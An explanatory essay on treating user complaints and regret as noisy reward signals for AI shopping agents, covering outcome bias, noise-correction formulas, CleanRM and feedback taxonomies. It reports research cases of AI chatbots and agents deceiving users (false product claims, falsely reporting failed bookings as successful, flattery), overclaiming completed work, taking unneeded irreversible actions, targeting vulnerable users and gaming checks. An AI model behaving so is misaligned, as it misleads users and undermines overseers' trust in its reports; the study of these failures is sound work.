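"Regret" in this experiment meant returning the product after learning whether it met a stated requirement, which is much narrower than the regret of a user who misses a sale. No prices fell after the purchase, no parcels arrived late and nobody changed their mind about wanting 8K. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that hindsight exposes misdescription. It doesn't test whether people who see an outcome can avoid blaming the agent for bad luck, and the experiments with dice suggest that they can't.

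Some returns might still have come from bad luck. If a chatbot correctly says that the listing doesn't give a resolution, and the user buys the product anyway and is disappointed, the user regrets a risk they knowingly took. The published regret rates don't separate such cases from cases where the chatbot lied.

The chatbot's false claims were mostly not honest mistakes, though. In a follow-up with the same shopping data, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, counted how often it claimed that a product had the required feature:

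| What the chatbot's table said | Before training on immediate ratings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |

They also estimated what the model took to be true from the probabilities it gave to the answers in a multiple-choice question. Its claims drifted away from these estimates, which stayed much more accurate. The model had become indifferent to describing the products correctly, more than confused about them. This is E on a large scale, and it contradicts the premise that hindsight relies on facts the agent lacked.

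### Many simulated outcomes or one real complaint

The hindsight value is an average over every outcome possible under the world model, so luck affects it very differently than it affects a complaint. With the earlier figures for B, buying today turns out $10 better than waiting in 90% of simulated weeks and $50 worse in the other 10%.

Over 100 simulated weeks, the average will favour buying today unless the price falls in 17 or more of them, which has a probability of about 2%. Complaints about a missed sale come only from the weeks when the price fell. Each one favours waiting, and collecting more doesn't help unless someone also counts the weeks without complaints.

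Averaging works only if the evaluator records how much the user gained or lost. In the earlier example of the two shops, an evaluator who only picked each week's winner would still favour the worse shop after a thousand simulated weeks. Liang and colleagues ask evaluators to pick a winner. This was harmless in their shop because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but it could do harm where prices change.

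The world model must also represent the future as uncertain. If a company replayed the actual week, including the sale, the result would again depend on luck.

### Errors that please the user

Hindsight feedback can still miss errors. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a user needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one qualified. The user bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. A buyer who learns only about their own purchase has nothing to complain about, and would have to see the other listings to discover that they overpaid by $180.

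Other errors go unreported because users like them. A well-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Several changes in the update, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

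Before the release, the company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. The company chose to rely on the users' approval despite the testers' doubts, and later described this as the wrong call.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good, and to add tests for flattery.

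The testers thought something was wrong with the replies just from reading them, without seeing how anyone's impulsive decision turned out. Users read the same replies, but a user who has just been told that their plan is brilliant is in a poor position to object. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, the company blamed its focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery and false claims, which satisfy users less as time passes. But long-term satisfaction also falls when a sensible plan fails through bad luck, so in trying to solve the problem of E, the company would introduce that of B.

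### From simulated users to real ones

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced worse behaviour on purpose. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The user tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted this, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

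The tool's failure was not the chatbot's fault, so a bad rating for reporting the failure was a complaint about bad luck. Training on those complaints created a real error where there had been none. Mistaking regret for error can therefore make an agent timid, and can also teach it to conceal the events that users regret.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove the offending conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a separate scenario about personal problems, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed.

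In 2024, the finding was open to the objection that its users were simulated. Data from real users has since supported part of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions, drew a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

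The ratings also depended on whether the user had noticed the harm. Approval was again above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of those users kept believing them. It was far below average when users regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them, which gave the company something to learn from.

These are correlations, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Severe cases were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a broader sample. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models (reward models that learn from comparisons) to choose among replies, and this neither increased nor reduced such behaviour much. A company's other training signals can evidently offset users' preference for the behaviour, but here they didn't outweigh that preference.

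Research on coding agents shows how much else users may miss. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting installed software. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, and the task could still count as solved.

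Users find some of these errors eventually. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied failures that users described online, and in 10.3% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered later that an agent had updated only 14 of 15 files. A company that ignored late complaints would lose this evidence. Even with these complaints, it hears only from users who checked the agent's work.

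Some false reports have a simpler cause than a desire for approval. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. They did so mostly when nothing in the tool's reply indicated the failure, and they reported the failure honestly when the reply did indicate it. An agent that invents a value has still been careless, but in these cases the easiest remedy is a clearer error message.

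### Would the complaint stand on the facts available at the time?

A better rule than ignoring late complaints is to accept a complaint at any time and judge it only on facts that were available to the agent when it acted. The agent could have known a fact before acting even if the user discovered it much later. Under this rule, similar complaints can have opposite results, depending on which facts were available to the agent.

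| The user's complaint | It stands if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| "The battery lasts half as long as you said." | The listing said 20 hours | The listing wrongly said 40, and the agent had no reason to doubt it |
| "It went on sale the next day." | A banner had announced the sale | The shop had given no notice |
| "The airline has no record of my booking." | The booking tool had returned an error | The airline confirmed the booking and then lost it |
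| "This television isn't 8K." | The agent said it was, though the listing gave no resolution | The agent said the listing gave no resolution, and the user took the risk |

The user's words are almost no help in choosing between the last two columns. That choice depends on the record of what the agent saw and said, so a complaint is most useful for finding the part of the record to check. An outcome-blind reviewer, by contrast, never learns about the battery and may not think to compare the claim with the listing.

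Sometimes the outcome is also evidence about the record. If nobody saved the listing and the battery dies after 20 hours, the battery life in the listing probably wasn't 40 hours. A reviewer can use the outcome this way without blaming the agent for it, because the conclusion is about what the agent could have read. The price drop in B isn't evidence of this kind, because shops often cut prices without notice.

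An agent can mislead a user with true statements, so checking each statement for truth is not enough. Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings made this practice, called "paltering", more common. An agent might say that reviewers love the battery but leave out the 20-hour figure. In the shopping data, paltering was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, when it did more harm than claims without evidence. The reviewer should therefore also ask whether the user would have made the same choice after seeing what the agent saw.

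A world model can apply the same test numerically if it receives the listing and the odds of a sale, but not the next day's price. The test doesn't require a complaint, so a reviewer with all the listings could apply it to a random sample of purchases that left users happy and find the $950 dishwasher.

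## Treating regret as label noise

Few companies have the time to review every order carefully, but they could review a sample, estimate how often complaints are misleading, and correct for that in the rest. Epidemiologists have long done the same with imperfect medical tests. The approach treats a complaint as an unreliable reading of a clean label, which is a careful judgement, made independently of the complaint, of whether the agent erred. Regret is noise in this reading because it makes correct work look bad.

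### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Pan and colleagues write the two noise ratios as Greek letters:

- **μ** (mu) is the probability that a user complains about a purchase the agent got right.
- **ν** (nu) is the probability that a user doesn't complain about a purchase the agent got wrong.

Price drops and second thoughts raise μ. Errors that users can't easily see, such as a false battery claim, raise ν.

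Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases and gets 80 of them wrong. Users complain about 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct purchases, so μ is 0.10 and ν is 0.40.

| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent erred** | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| **The agent did not err** | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Errors are six times as likely as correct purchases to draw a complaint, but correct purchases are so common that only 34% of complaints are about errors. Using the share of purchases without complaints as the agent's success rate would give 86%, when the true rate is 92%.

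A company that knows the two ratios can recover the true figure. The silent cases consist of correct purchases that nobody complained about and errors that nobody reported. If θ is the true success rate and p is the share of purchases without a complaint, then

p = (1 − μ)θ + ν(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − ν) / (1 − μ − ν) = (0.86 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.92.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for tests in which one AI model marks another's answers, and show that the uncorrected figure can err in either direction. With the ratios above, the uncorrected figure understates an agent's success rate if the true rate is above 80% and overstates it if the true rate is lower. For example, if an agent got half its purchases wrong, 65% of its purchases would still draw no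 complaint.

### Correcting the training loss

Correcting an average is enough for evaluation, but training needs a correction for each example. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) provides one by replacing the usual loss with a corrected loss, whose average over the label noise equals the usual loss on the true label.

Let ℓ₁ be the loss the reward model would incur if the clean label said "correct", and ℓ₀ the loss if it said "error". We need a replacement loss for silent cases, S, and another for complaints, C. A correct purchase ends in silence with probability 1 − μ and in a complaint with probability μ, while an error ends in silence with probability ν. For the averages to come out right, we need

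(1 − μ)S + μC = ℓ₁

νS + (1 − ν)C = ℓ₀.

The solution is

S = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

C = [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

In the example, S = 1.2ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀ and C = 1.8ℓ₀ − 0.8ℓ₁. If the reward model gives all 1,000 purchases the same score, the total loss is

860(1.2ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀) + 140(1.8ℓ₀ − 0.8ℓ₁) = 920ℓ₁ + 80ℓ₀.

With clean labels, 920 correct purchases and 80 errors would have produced exactly this loss. The losses also match on average when the scores differ, because the two equations hold for each purchase separately. Statisticians call such a loss unbiased.

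The correction doesn't identify which complaints are unfair. A complaint about an overcharge still gets the same loss as one about a price drop. In effect, each silent purchase counts as 1.2 successes and each complaint as −0.8 of a success, and these exaggerations cancel out only over many cases.

The formulas also require μ + ν to be below 1, which means users must be more likely to complain after an error than after a correct purchase. If complaints were equally likely in both cases, they would provide no information about errors, and the formulas would divide by zero. The correction also gets less reliable as μ + ν approaches 1. The guarantee that Natarajan and colleagues prove includes a term that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − μ − ν), so a company needs far more data to get the same accuracy.

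Rare signals are close to the limit. On the chatbot that Han and colleagues studied, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. If 90% of its messages are good and only good ones get hearts, then μ, here the chance that a good message gets no heart, is about 0.999. The correction then has to count each heart as 900 good messages, so a few hearts from users who were only saying goodbye would badly distort the result.

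Natarajan and colleagues also describe a simpler remedy for yes/no decisions, moving the cut-off. A reward model trained on raw complaints should predict a 90% chance of silence for a purchase that is certainly correct and a 40% chance for one that is certainly wrong. The cut-off should therefore move from 50% to 65%, halfway between the two, because a purchase with a prediction above 65% is more likely right than wrong.

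### What complaint counts can't settle

The example assumed that the company knew both ratios. In practice it sees only the 140 complaints, and very different agents could have produced them. Each row below describes 1,000 purchases where users report 60% of errors.

| Errors | Reported errors | Complaints about correct purchases | Total complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 12 | 128 (13%) | 140 |
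| 80 (8%) | 48 | 92 (10%) | 140 |
| 200 (20%) | 120 | 20 (2.5%) | 140 |

The agent in the top row is fairly reliable, and the one in the bottom row gets one in five purchases wrong. Another million purchases wouldn't distinguish them, because the complaint rate would still be 14% in each case. The company doesn't know the 60% either, so still more combinations are possible.

According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), earlier methods got around this by relying on error rates known in advance, additional assumptions, clean labels, or several noisy labels for each case. A purchase usually has only one user, so several labels are hard to get. The wording of complaints may help, as far as the company can believe it, but silent users don't write anything. Clean labels are therefore the most dependable option, and the company needs them for purchases that drew no complaint as well as for those that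 did.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for agents trained with automatic checks. Suppose a check never fails a correct answer but passes some wrong ones. The training record would look the same if all those passing answers were correct, so no monitor that uses only the record can find the wrong ones. They also prove that no adjustment to the training based only on the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. A passing answer corresponds to a purchase without a complaint. The proof assumes that nobody marks down correct work, so it leaves out regret, but adding regret would only make the record harder to interpret.

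They demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to a rule. The automatic check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then repeated the training, using the true labels for a random quarter of the passing answers to push the model away from wrong answers that passed, and 95.2% of its answers were correct.

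That is an impressive result for partial auditing, but the task had one obvious shortcut that a modest number of audits could expose, while a shopping agent can go wrong in many unrelated ways. Auditing a quarter of all silent purchases would also be a huge job for people, although an AI reviewer with access to the logs might manage it.

### How many purchases to audit

Suppose the company now has 10,000 purchases in the same proportions as before, so 1,400 drew complaints. Reviewers audit a random 200 of these and a random 200 of the silent purchases. They work without seeing the outcome or knowing which purchases drew complaints, to limit outcome bias. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is roughly

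1.96 × √(share with errors × share without errors / 200).

| Audited group | Share with errors | Margin of error | Implied errors per 1,000 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 complaints | 34% | ±6.6 points | 48 ± 9 |
| 200 silent purchases | 3.7% | ±2.6 points | 32 ± 23 |

Across all groups, the estimated error rate is 8%, give or take 2.4 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the silent purchases, even though few of them contain errors, because each audited silent purchase represents 43 purchases, while each audited complaint represents only seven. With 400 audits, the company would get a slightly more precise estimate by using about 70% of them on silent purchases. Auditing mainly complaints would find more errors per hour but make the estimate less precise.

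The estimate of ν is even less certain. If 48 errors per 1,000 purchases led to complaints and between 9 and 55 went unreported, ν could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.53. Lee and colleagues give a formula for how this kind of uncertainty affects the corrected success rate, so that a company doesn't report 92% with more confidence than its audits justify.

### Reusing the ratios

A company that has measured μ and ν once might want to keep using them. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the agent's error rate changes, as long as the chance of a complaint depends only on whether the agent erred. Regret easily breaks this condition. Suppose complaints rise from 14% to 20% one month. With the old μ and ν, the formula gives a success rate of 80%, down from 92%. But if the shops held big sales that month, μ may have risen from 10% to 16.5% while the agent's success rate stayed at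 92%.

Reusing the old ratios is even riskier when the company compares two versions of an agent. Suppose the new version errs in 10% of purchases instead of 8%, but its errors are harder to notice, so ν is 0.60 instead of 0.40. The complaint rate falls from 14% to 13%. Using the old ratios, the company would estimate that the success rate rose from 92% to 94%, when it actually fell to 90%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that, with AI judges, the bias from shared ratios grows in proportion to 1/(1 − μ − ν). In one test, AI judges marked two models' answers to university-level questions. For one of the judges, 1 − μ − ν was 0.40 for the first model and 0.52 for the second in mathematics, but 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. Using the same ratios for both models in a biology comparison led to the wrong choice of model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends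 measuring the ratios separately for each model before deciding whether to share them, but this requires much of the work that sharing was supposed to avoid.

### When some purchases attract more regret

If complaints about correct work were equally likely for all purchases, they might do little harm. A correct purchase would earn an average reward of 0.9 and an error 0.4, so the agent would still earn more by avoiding errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that, for a common form of reinforcement learning, such noise shrinks the learning signal by the factor 1 − μ − ν, which is 0.5 here. The agent improves less because the penalty for drifting from its starting point stays the same while the signal shrinks. Correcting for the noise raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

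*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that noise did even less damage to a coding model. Corrupting up to 20% of the rewards at random lowered its average score by less than one percentage point, and corrupting 30% lowered it by about two. The test used only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger. Still, a company whose regret complaints really were random might reasonably leave them in.

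But users regret some kinds of purchases much more often than others. Suppose the agent also buys concert tickets, whose resale prices often fall before the show, and 30% of users with a correct purchase complain. The agent errs in 8% of ticket purchases, as it does elsewhere, and users again report 60% of the errors.

| | Other purchases | Concert tickets |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 92% | 92% |
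| μ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share without a complaint | 86% | 67.6% |
| Corrected with μ = 0.10 | 92% | 55% |
| Corrected with the right μ | 92% | 92% |

Without any correction, tickets look 18 points worse than other purchases. Applying the general ratio, which is wrong for tickets, widens the gap to 37 points, because dividing by 0.5 doubles it. An agent trained on those scores would learn to avoid tickets, for example by choosing a restaurant voucher when asked for a birthday present.

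The company could audit tickets separately, but the same problem would recur within that category. Prices may fall more often for stadium tours than for small club shows, and people who buy tickets months ahead have more time to change their minds.

### CleanRM: a ratio for every case

Pan and colleagues try to solve this by estimating μ and ν for each example. Their method, CleanRM, needs a large set of examples with noisy labels and a small set with clean labels. For a shopping agent, it would work as follows.

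1. **Guess the ratios.** A small neural network reads the request and the agent's response and outputs two numbers, its estimates of μ and ν for that purchase. A language model first converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. **Undo the noise.** The method turns each observed label r (1 for silence, 0 for a complaint) into an estimate of the clean label, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). With the ratios from the first example, this gives the familiar 1.2 for silence and −0.8 for a complaint.
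3. **Compare the estimates with the clean labels.** The method matches noisy examples to clean ones at the lowest total cost, a technique called optimal transport. A match costs more if the labels differ and if the content differs, so the method tends to compare ticket purchases with audited ticket purchases.
4. **Adjust the guesses.** Training changes the first network to lower the matching cost, and repeats until the estimated labels resemble the clean ones as closely as possible.
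5. **Train the reward model.** The reward model learns from all the noisy examples, using the corrected loss with each example's own ratios.

The content cost in step 3 matters most, because without it the network could get the overall proportion of good labels right while assigning them to the wrong purchases.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets of rated chatbot responses, using clean labels for 5% of the training data. They measured how well the reward model predicted clean labels it hadn't seen. Their main measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

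| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one global ratio | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Ratio per example, older correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Best rival method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Giving each example its own ratios accounts for most of the improvement over the global ratio. But the comparison is a little unfair to global ratios, because the global version used a single number for both μ and ν. In the shopping example μ is 0.10 and ν is 0.40, so a company would do better with two global numbers than with one. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.100 and 0.343 that would close.

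CleanRM also beats its best rival by much less than it beats uncorrected training. The rival method SelectiveRM reached 0.286 on HelpSteer without clean labels. This is consistent with the argument that complaints alone can't distinguish regret from error, because such methods also rely on assumptions about how the noise arises, and those assumptions may have suited this test. Several rivals did better than CleanRM on HelpSteer by another measure, the average size of the prediction error.

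The gains carried over to chatbots trained with the reward models. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, an 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 79.4% of prompts after training with CleanRM, compared with 66.5% after training with the uncorrected reward model.

Pan and colleagues created all of this noise by flipping some clean labels, rather than collecting it from real users. The probability of a flip depended on the example, and they computed it from another reward model. This made the noise a function of the text, and CleanRM's first network tries to learn such a function. Complaints about price drops, however, depend on the next day's price, which isn't in the text. In a separate test of different noise levels, the highest flipping rate was 20% in each direction, half the ν in the shopping example. The clean labels are also less reliable than their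 name suggests, because those for UltraFeedback are scores from GPT-4.

Errors would also be scarce in a company's real refund data. The proof that CleanRM finds the right ratios assumes that clean labels of both kinds exist close to every case. If a company audits 5% of 1,000 purchases, it gets 50 clean labels, of which about four are errors. Four errors are too few to estimate how ν varies between tickets, headphones and hotel rooms. With 100,000 purchases, the same audit rate would find about 400 errors, but the company would have to pay for 5,000 audits.

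### Is regret really noise?

Regret counts as noise only when complaints are used to judge whether the agent erred. A user who regrets a purchase is unhappy, so a company measuring users' happiness would treat the same complaint as accurate. Even for judging agent error, regret differs from the noise that these corrections assume.

Natarajan and colleagues assume that each label flips independently of the others. But a sale can upset everyone who bought the same headphones that week, so their labels may flip together. If the 92 unfair complaints in the first example had 92 unrelated causes, another 1,000 purchases would bring a similar number, usually between about 75 and 110. If most of them came from one sale, the next 1,000 purchases might bring hardly any. Ratios measured in the week of the sale would be wrong for other weeks. Auditing more purchases from that week wouldn't help, so the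 company would need audits from many weeks.

Because luck comes in clusters, a company can also learn a good deal about μ without any audits. Suppose it compares purchases of the same product from the same shop, and finds complaints about 12% of them when the price stayed steady and 32% when it fell unexpectedly. The agent couldn't foresee the price, so its error rate should be about the same in both groups, and the extra 20 percentage points must be almost entirely regret. This method works only for luck that leaves a record, such as price changes and courier delays, and not for a change of mind.

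People also differ in how readily they complain. Suppose half of all users never complain about correct purchases and the other half complain about 20% of them, so the average is still 10%. If the second group favours one shop, a reward model without information about the buyer will score purchases from that shop too low. Adding users' complaint histories to the model's inputs would solve that but could create a worse problem. Unless the company also estimates ν correctly for the users who rarely complain, the agent could learn that errors reduce its reward less with them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when it learned to recognise the few users who would reward harmful encouragement.

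Complaints like D, about the heavy headphones, may have no clean label, because careful reviewers could disagree about them. Pan and colleagues give a comparable example of two good replies to a user, one practical and one sympathetic. They count the practical reply as truly better and treat a preference for sympathy as noise. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If a company uses such a rule for D, the measured noise ratios will depend on the rule as much as on the users. It may be more honest to record the share of reviewers who saw an error and train on that share instead of a yes-or-no label.

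### Who bothers to complain

According to Wang and colleagues, whether users leave any signal depends partly on the task. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a reply from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as bad would learn to score casual conversation low.

Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate whether the user liked the answer and another to estimate whether the user was inclined to act. It uses the two estimates to divide the silent cases between satisfied and dissatisfied users. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these divisions are correct. The log alone can't guarantee that they are, because it shows only the product of two probabilities: that a user is unhappy, and that an unhappy user complains. If 10% of users complain about a kind of purchase,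 perhaps 20% were unhappy and half of them complained, or perhaps 50% were unhappy and a fifth of them complained. ImplicitRM did well in tests, but Wang and colleagues also simulated the users' reluctance, so the tests don't show whether the method can separate dissatisfaction from willingness to complain in real data.

*CausalRM* adds that users mostly give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. A reward model that learns only from cases with feedback would be trained mostly on delighted and furious users, although most of the purchases it later has to score are unremarkable. Correcting the labels doesn't change this mix of cases, so *CausalRM* tries to correct for both label noise and selection.

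Selection may also depend on how the user delegated. If users complain less about purchases they approved themselves, a company can't measure μ on those and apply it to purchases the agent made alone. Random audits of purchases that drew no complaints avoid much of this problem, because the company chooses which cases to examine instead of relying on users to report them.

### Anchor signals

Audits are expensive, so it would help to find some event in the log that already reveals the truth in the cases where it occurs. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, call such an event an anchor. They worked with notifications on Twitter and wanted to know how likely it was that a user valued one, given everything the user did with it. Their anchor was the "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody who clicked it had valued the notification, and that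 the anchor met three conditions:

- Whatever else the user did, clicking the button remains related to whether they valued the notification.
- Clicking it doesn't cause any of the other recorded behaviour.
- Once someone has clicked it, knowing whether they had opened the notification first says nothing more about whether they valued it.

Given these conditions and a few other inputs, the data determine how much every other kind of behaviour reveals about what a user values. In the final model, a user who clicked on a notification had a 65% chance of valuing it, and one who replied had a 93% chance.

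The results depended heavily on modelling the relationships between behaviours correctly. When Milli and colleagues treated all behaviours as independent once the user's opinion was known, the model produced negative probabilities for almost all of them. Another version, which left out the fact that people often open a notification before deciding to see fewer like it, treated most kinds of engagement as a sign that the user did not value the notification. The other inputs were also rough, including an assumption that notifications sent at random had no value. Milli and colleagues checked that the final numbers were plausible but did not compare them with clean labels.

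A strong signal can still be a poor anchor. Milli and colleagues reject Twitter's "Favorite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Card disputes are a poor anchor for agent error for a similar reason, since some customers dispute a charge only because they regret it. A receipt that exceeds the price limit in the recorded intent is a better anchor. It nearly always means that the agent or the seller made a mistake, and a program can detect it whether or not the user complained.

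Such an anchor shows directly how often users report overcharging. If a company finds 50 overcharges in its logs and 40 of those users complained, ν is about 0.2 for overcharges. It is harder to apply that figure to other errors. Suppose the company also confirms ten complaints about false battery claims. If users report false claims as reliably as they report overcharges, the agent made about 12 of them. If users report only one false claim in ten, it made about 100.

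## How far a complaint's stated reason can be believed

Noise correction treats all complaints alike, although many users explain why they are unhappy. "You went over my limit" suggests an agent error, while "I've just seen them cheaper" suggests regret. A company that could trust such reasons would need far fewer audits. People chatting with an AI system have little motive to misstate their reasons, since an accurate complaint is the quickest way to a better answer, but their wording is often ambiguous. People seeking a refund have to give a more definite reason, but they may have a motive to misstate it if only certain kinds of fault qualify.

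### Four kinds of negative feedback

Users often comment on a chatbot's answer while asking for something else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such comments in 300 public conversations. They kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive, and found 101 pieces of feedback among these. Only nine were positive, perhaps because a user gains something by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it. They sorted the other 92 into four kinds, shown here with examples from the headphone purchase.

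| Kind | Cases | Example | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | 37 | "Headphones under $200, please" | The agent missed a stated term, or the first wording was unclear |
| Asking for clarification | 24 | "Do these fold?" | The user had an unstated preference, or just has another question |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | 18 | "No, I wanted over-ear ones" | An error if the request mentioned it, otherwise an unstated preference or a new wish |
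| Pointing out an error, without a correction | 13 | "That's wrong" | The agent made an error, or the user is mistaken |

The four kinds describe how the user responds, not what the user asked for, so none of them corresponds to agent error. A user would write "I wanted over-ear ones" after requesting over-ear headphones, after having them in mind without mentioning them, or after first thinking of them on opening the box. The original request shows whether the user asked for them. Nothing in the conversation distinguishes the other two cases, and the user may not be able to tell them apart either, because people are bad at reconstructing what they thought before they knew how something turned out.

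A repeated request is probably the best sign of an error, because a reader can compare the two versions and see whether the second adds anything, which it often does. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the same four kinds and gives "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" as an example of rephrasing. The user is repeating a request, but the first version hadn't ruled out condos.

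Requests for clarification are the hardest to tell from ordinary conversation. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples, a user asked how a chatbot worked, got a general answer, and then asked whether they could make one on their own computer. The researchers had treated the follow-up question as a new request, but their automatic method flagged it as a complaint that something was missing, and they concede that it could be one.

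That method used a language model to find feedback. The model flagged 134 passages, but only 58 of them matched the researchers' own list of 101, so more than half of what it flagged was not feedback, and it missed 43 real cases. Liu and colleagues gave a different model, GPT-4o-mini, the harder task of labelling each user message as positive, negative or no feedback. Only 30% of the messages it labelled negative were actually negative feedback, and it found 58% of all the negative feedback.

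Current models would probably do better, but people find the task hard too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured agreement of 0.65 between two annotators on whether a message contained feedback, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both annotators saw feedback, they chose the same kind 79% of the time. A company that mines conversations for complaints should therefore expect some of the messages it labels as complaints to be follow-up questions from satisfied users. This noise is separate from regret.

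Vague requests might explain many complaints, since they leave more preferences unstated. Liu and colleagues compared two collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from a site where people try out and rank chatbots. WildChat comes from people who shared their logs in exchange for free chatbot access for everyday tasks. In LMSYS, requests that drew complaints scored 0.22 for specificity, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat, both kinds of request scored 0.24. Vagueness may therefore matter less when people are trying to get something done than when they are testing a chatbot.

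### How much a complaint adds to the request

Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears more directly on what complaints contain, using 1,000 exchanges from each collection.

1. Take a request, the chatbot's answer, the user's complaint and the chatbot's revised answer.
2. Have a reward model score both answers as replies to the original request alone.
3. Have it score them again with the complaint in view as well.
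4. Count how often the revised answer beats the original in each case.

They repeated this with two answers from GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the original chatbots. It wrote one as a revision, having seen the original answer and the complaint, and the other from scratch, having seen only the request. These are the rates at which each beat the original answer:

| | LMSYS, complaint in view | LMSYS, request only | WildChat, complaint in view | WildChat, request only |
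|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot's revision | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| Stronger model's revision | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Stronger model's fresh answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |

Suppose a user complains that the headphones cost $230, and the agent finds a pair for $190. The new pair fits the original instruction better, so it should win whether or not the judge has read the complaint. If the user complains about the weight instead, a judge will see a lighter pair as an improvement only if they know that weight matters. A large gap between the win rates with and without the complaint suggests that many complaints added something to the request, such as a preference the user hadn't stated or a new wish.

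The gap for the original chatbot's revision in LMSYS is 33 percentage points, so in at least 33% of exchanges the revision won only when the reward model was given the complaint. In WildChat the figure is at least 45%. The fresh answers serve as a control, and their rates hardly change, so giving the reward model the complaint doesn't automatically favour whatever answer is new.

The gap could also arise because a revision is the next message in a conversation, so it may begin with an apology or supply only the missing part, such as the label for one axis of a chart. Such a revision would read badly as a reply to the original request, even if the complaint had only repeated that request. The stronger model's revisions may have this problem less often, because the researchers wanted improved versions of the original answer. Consistent with this, the gap is somewhat smaller for those revisions.

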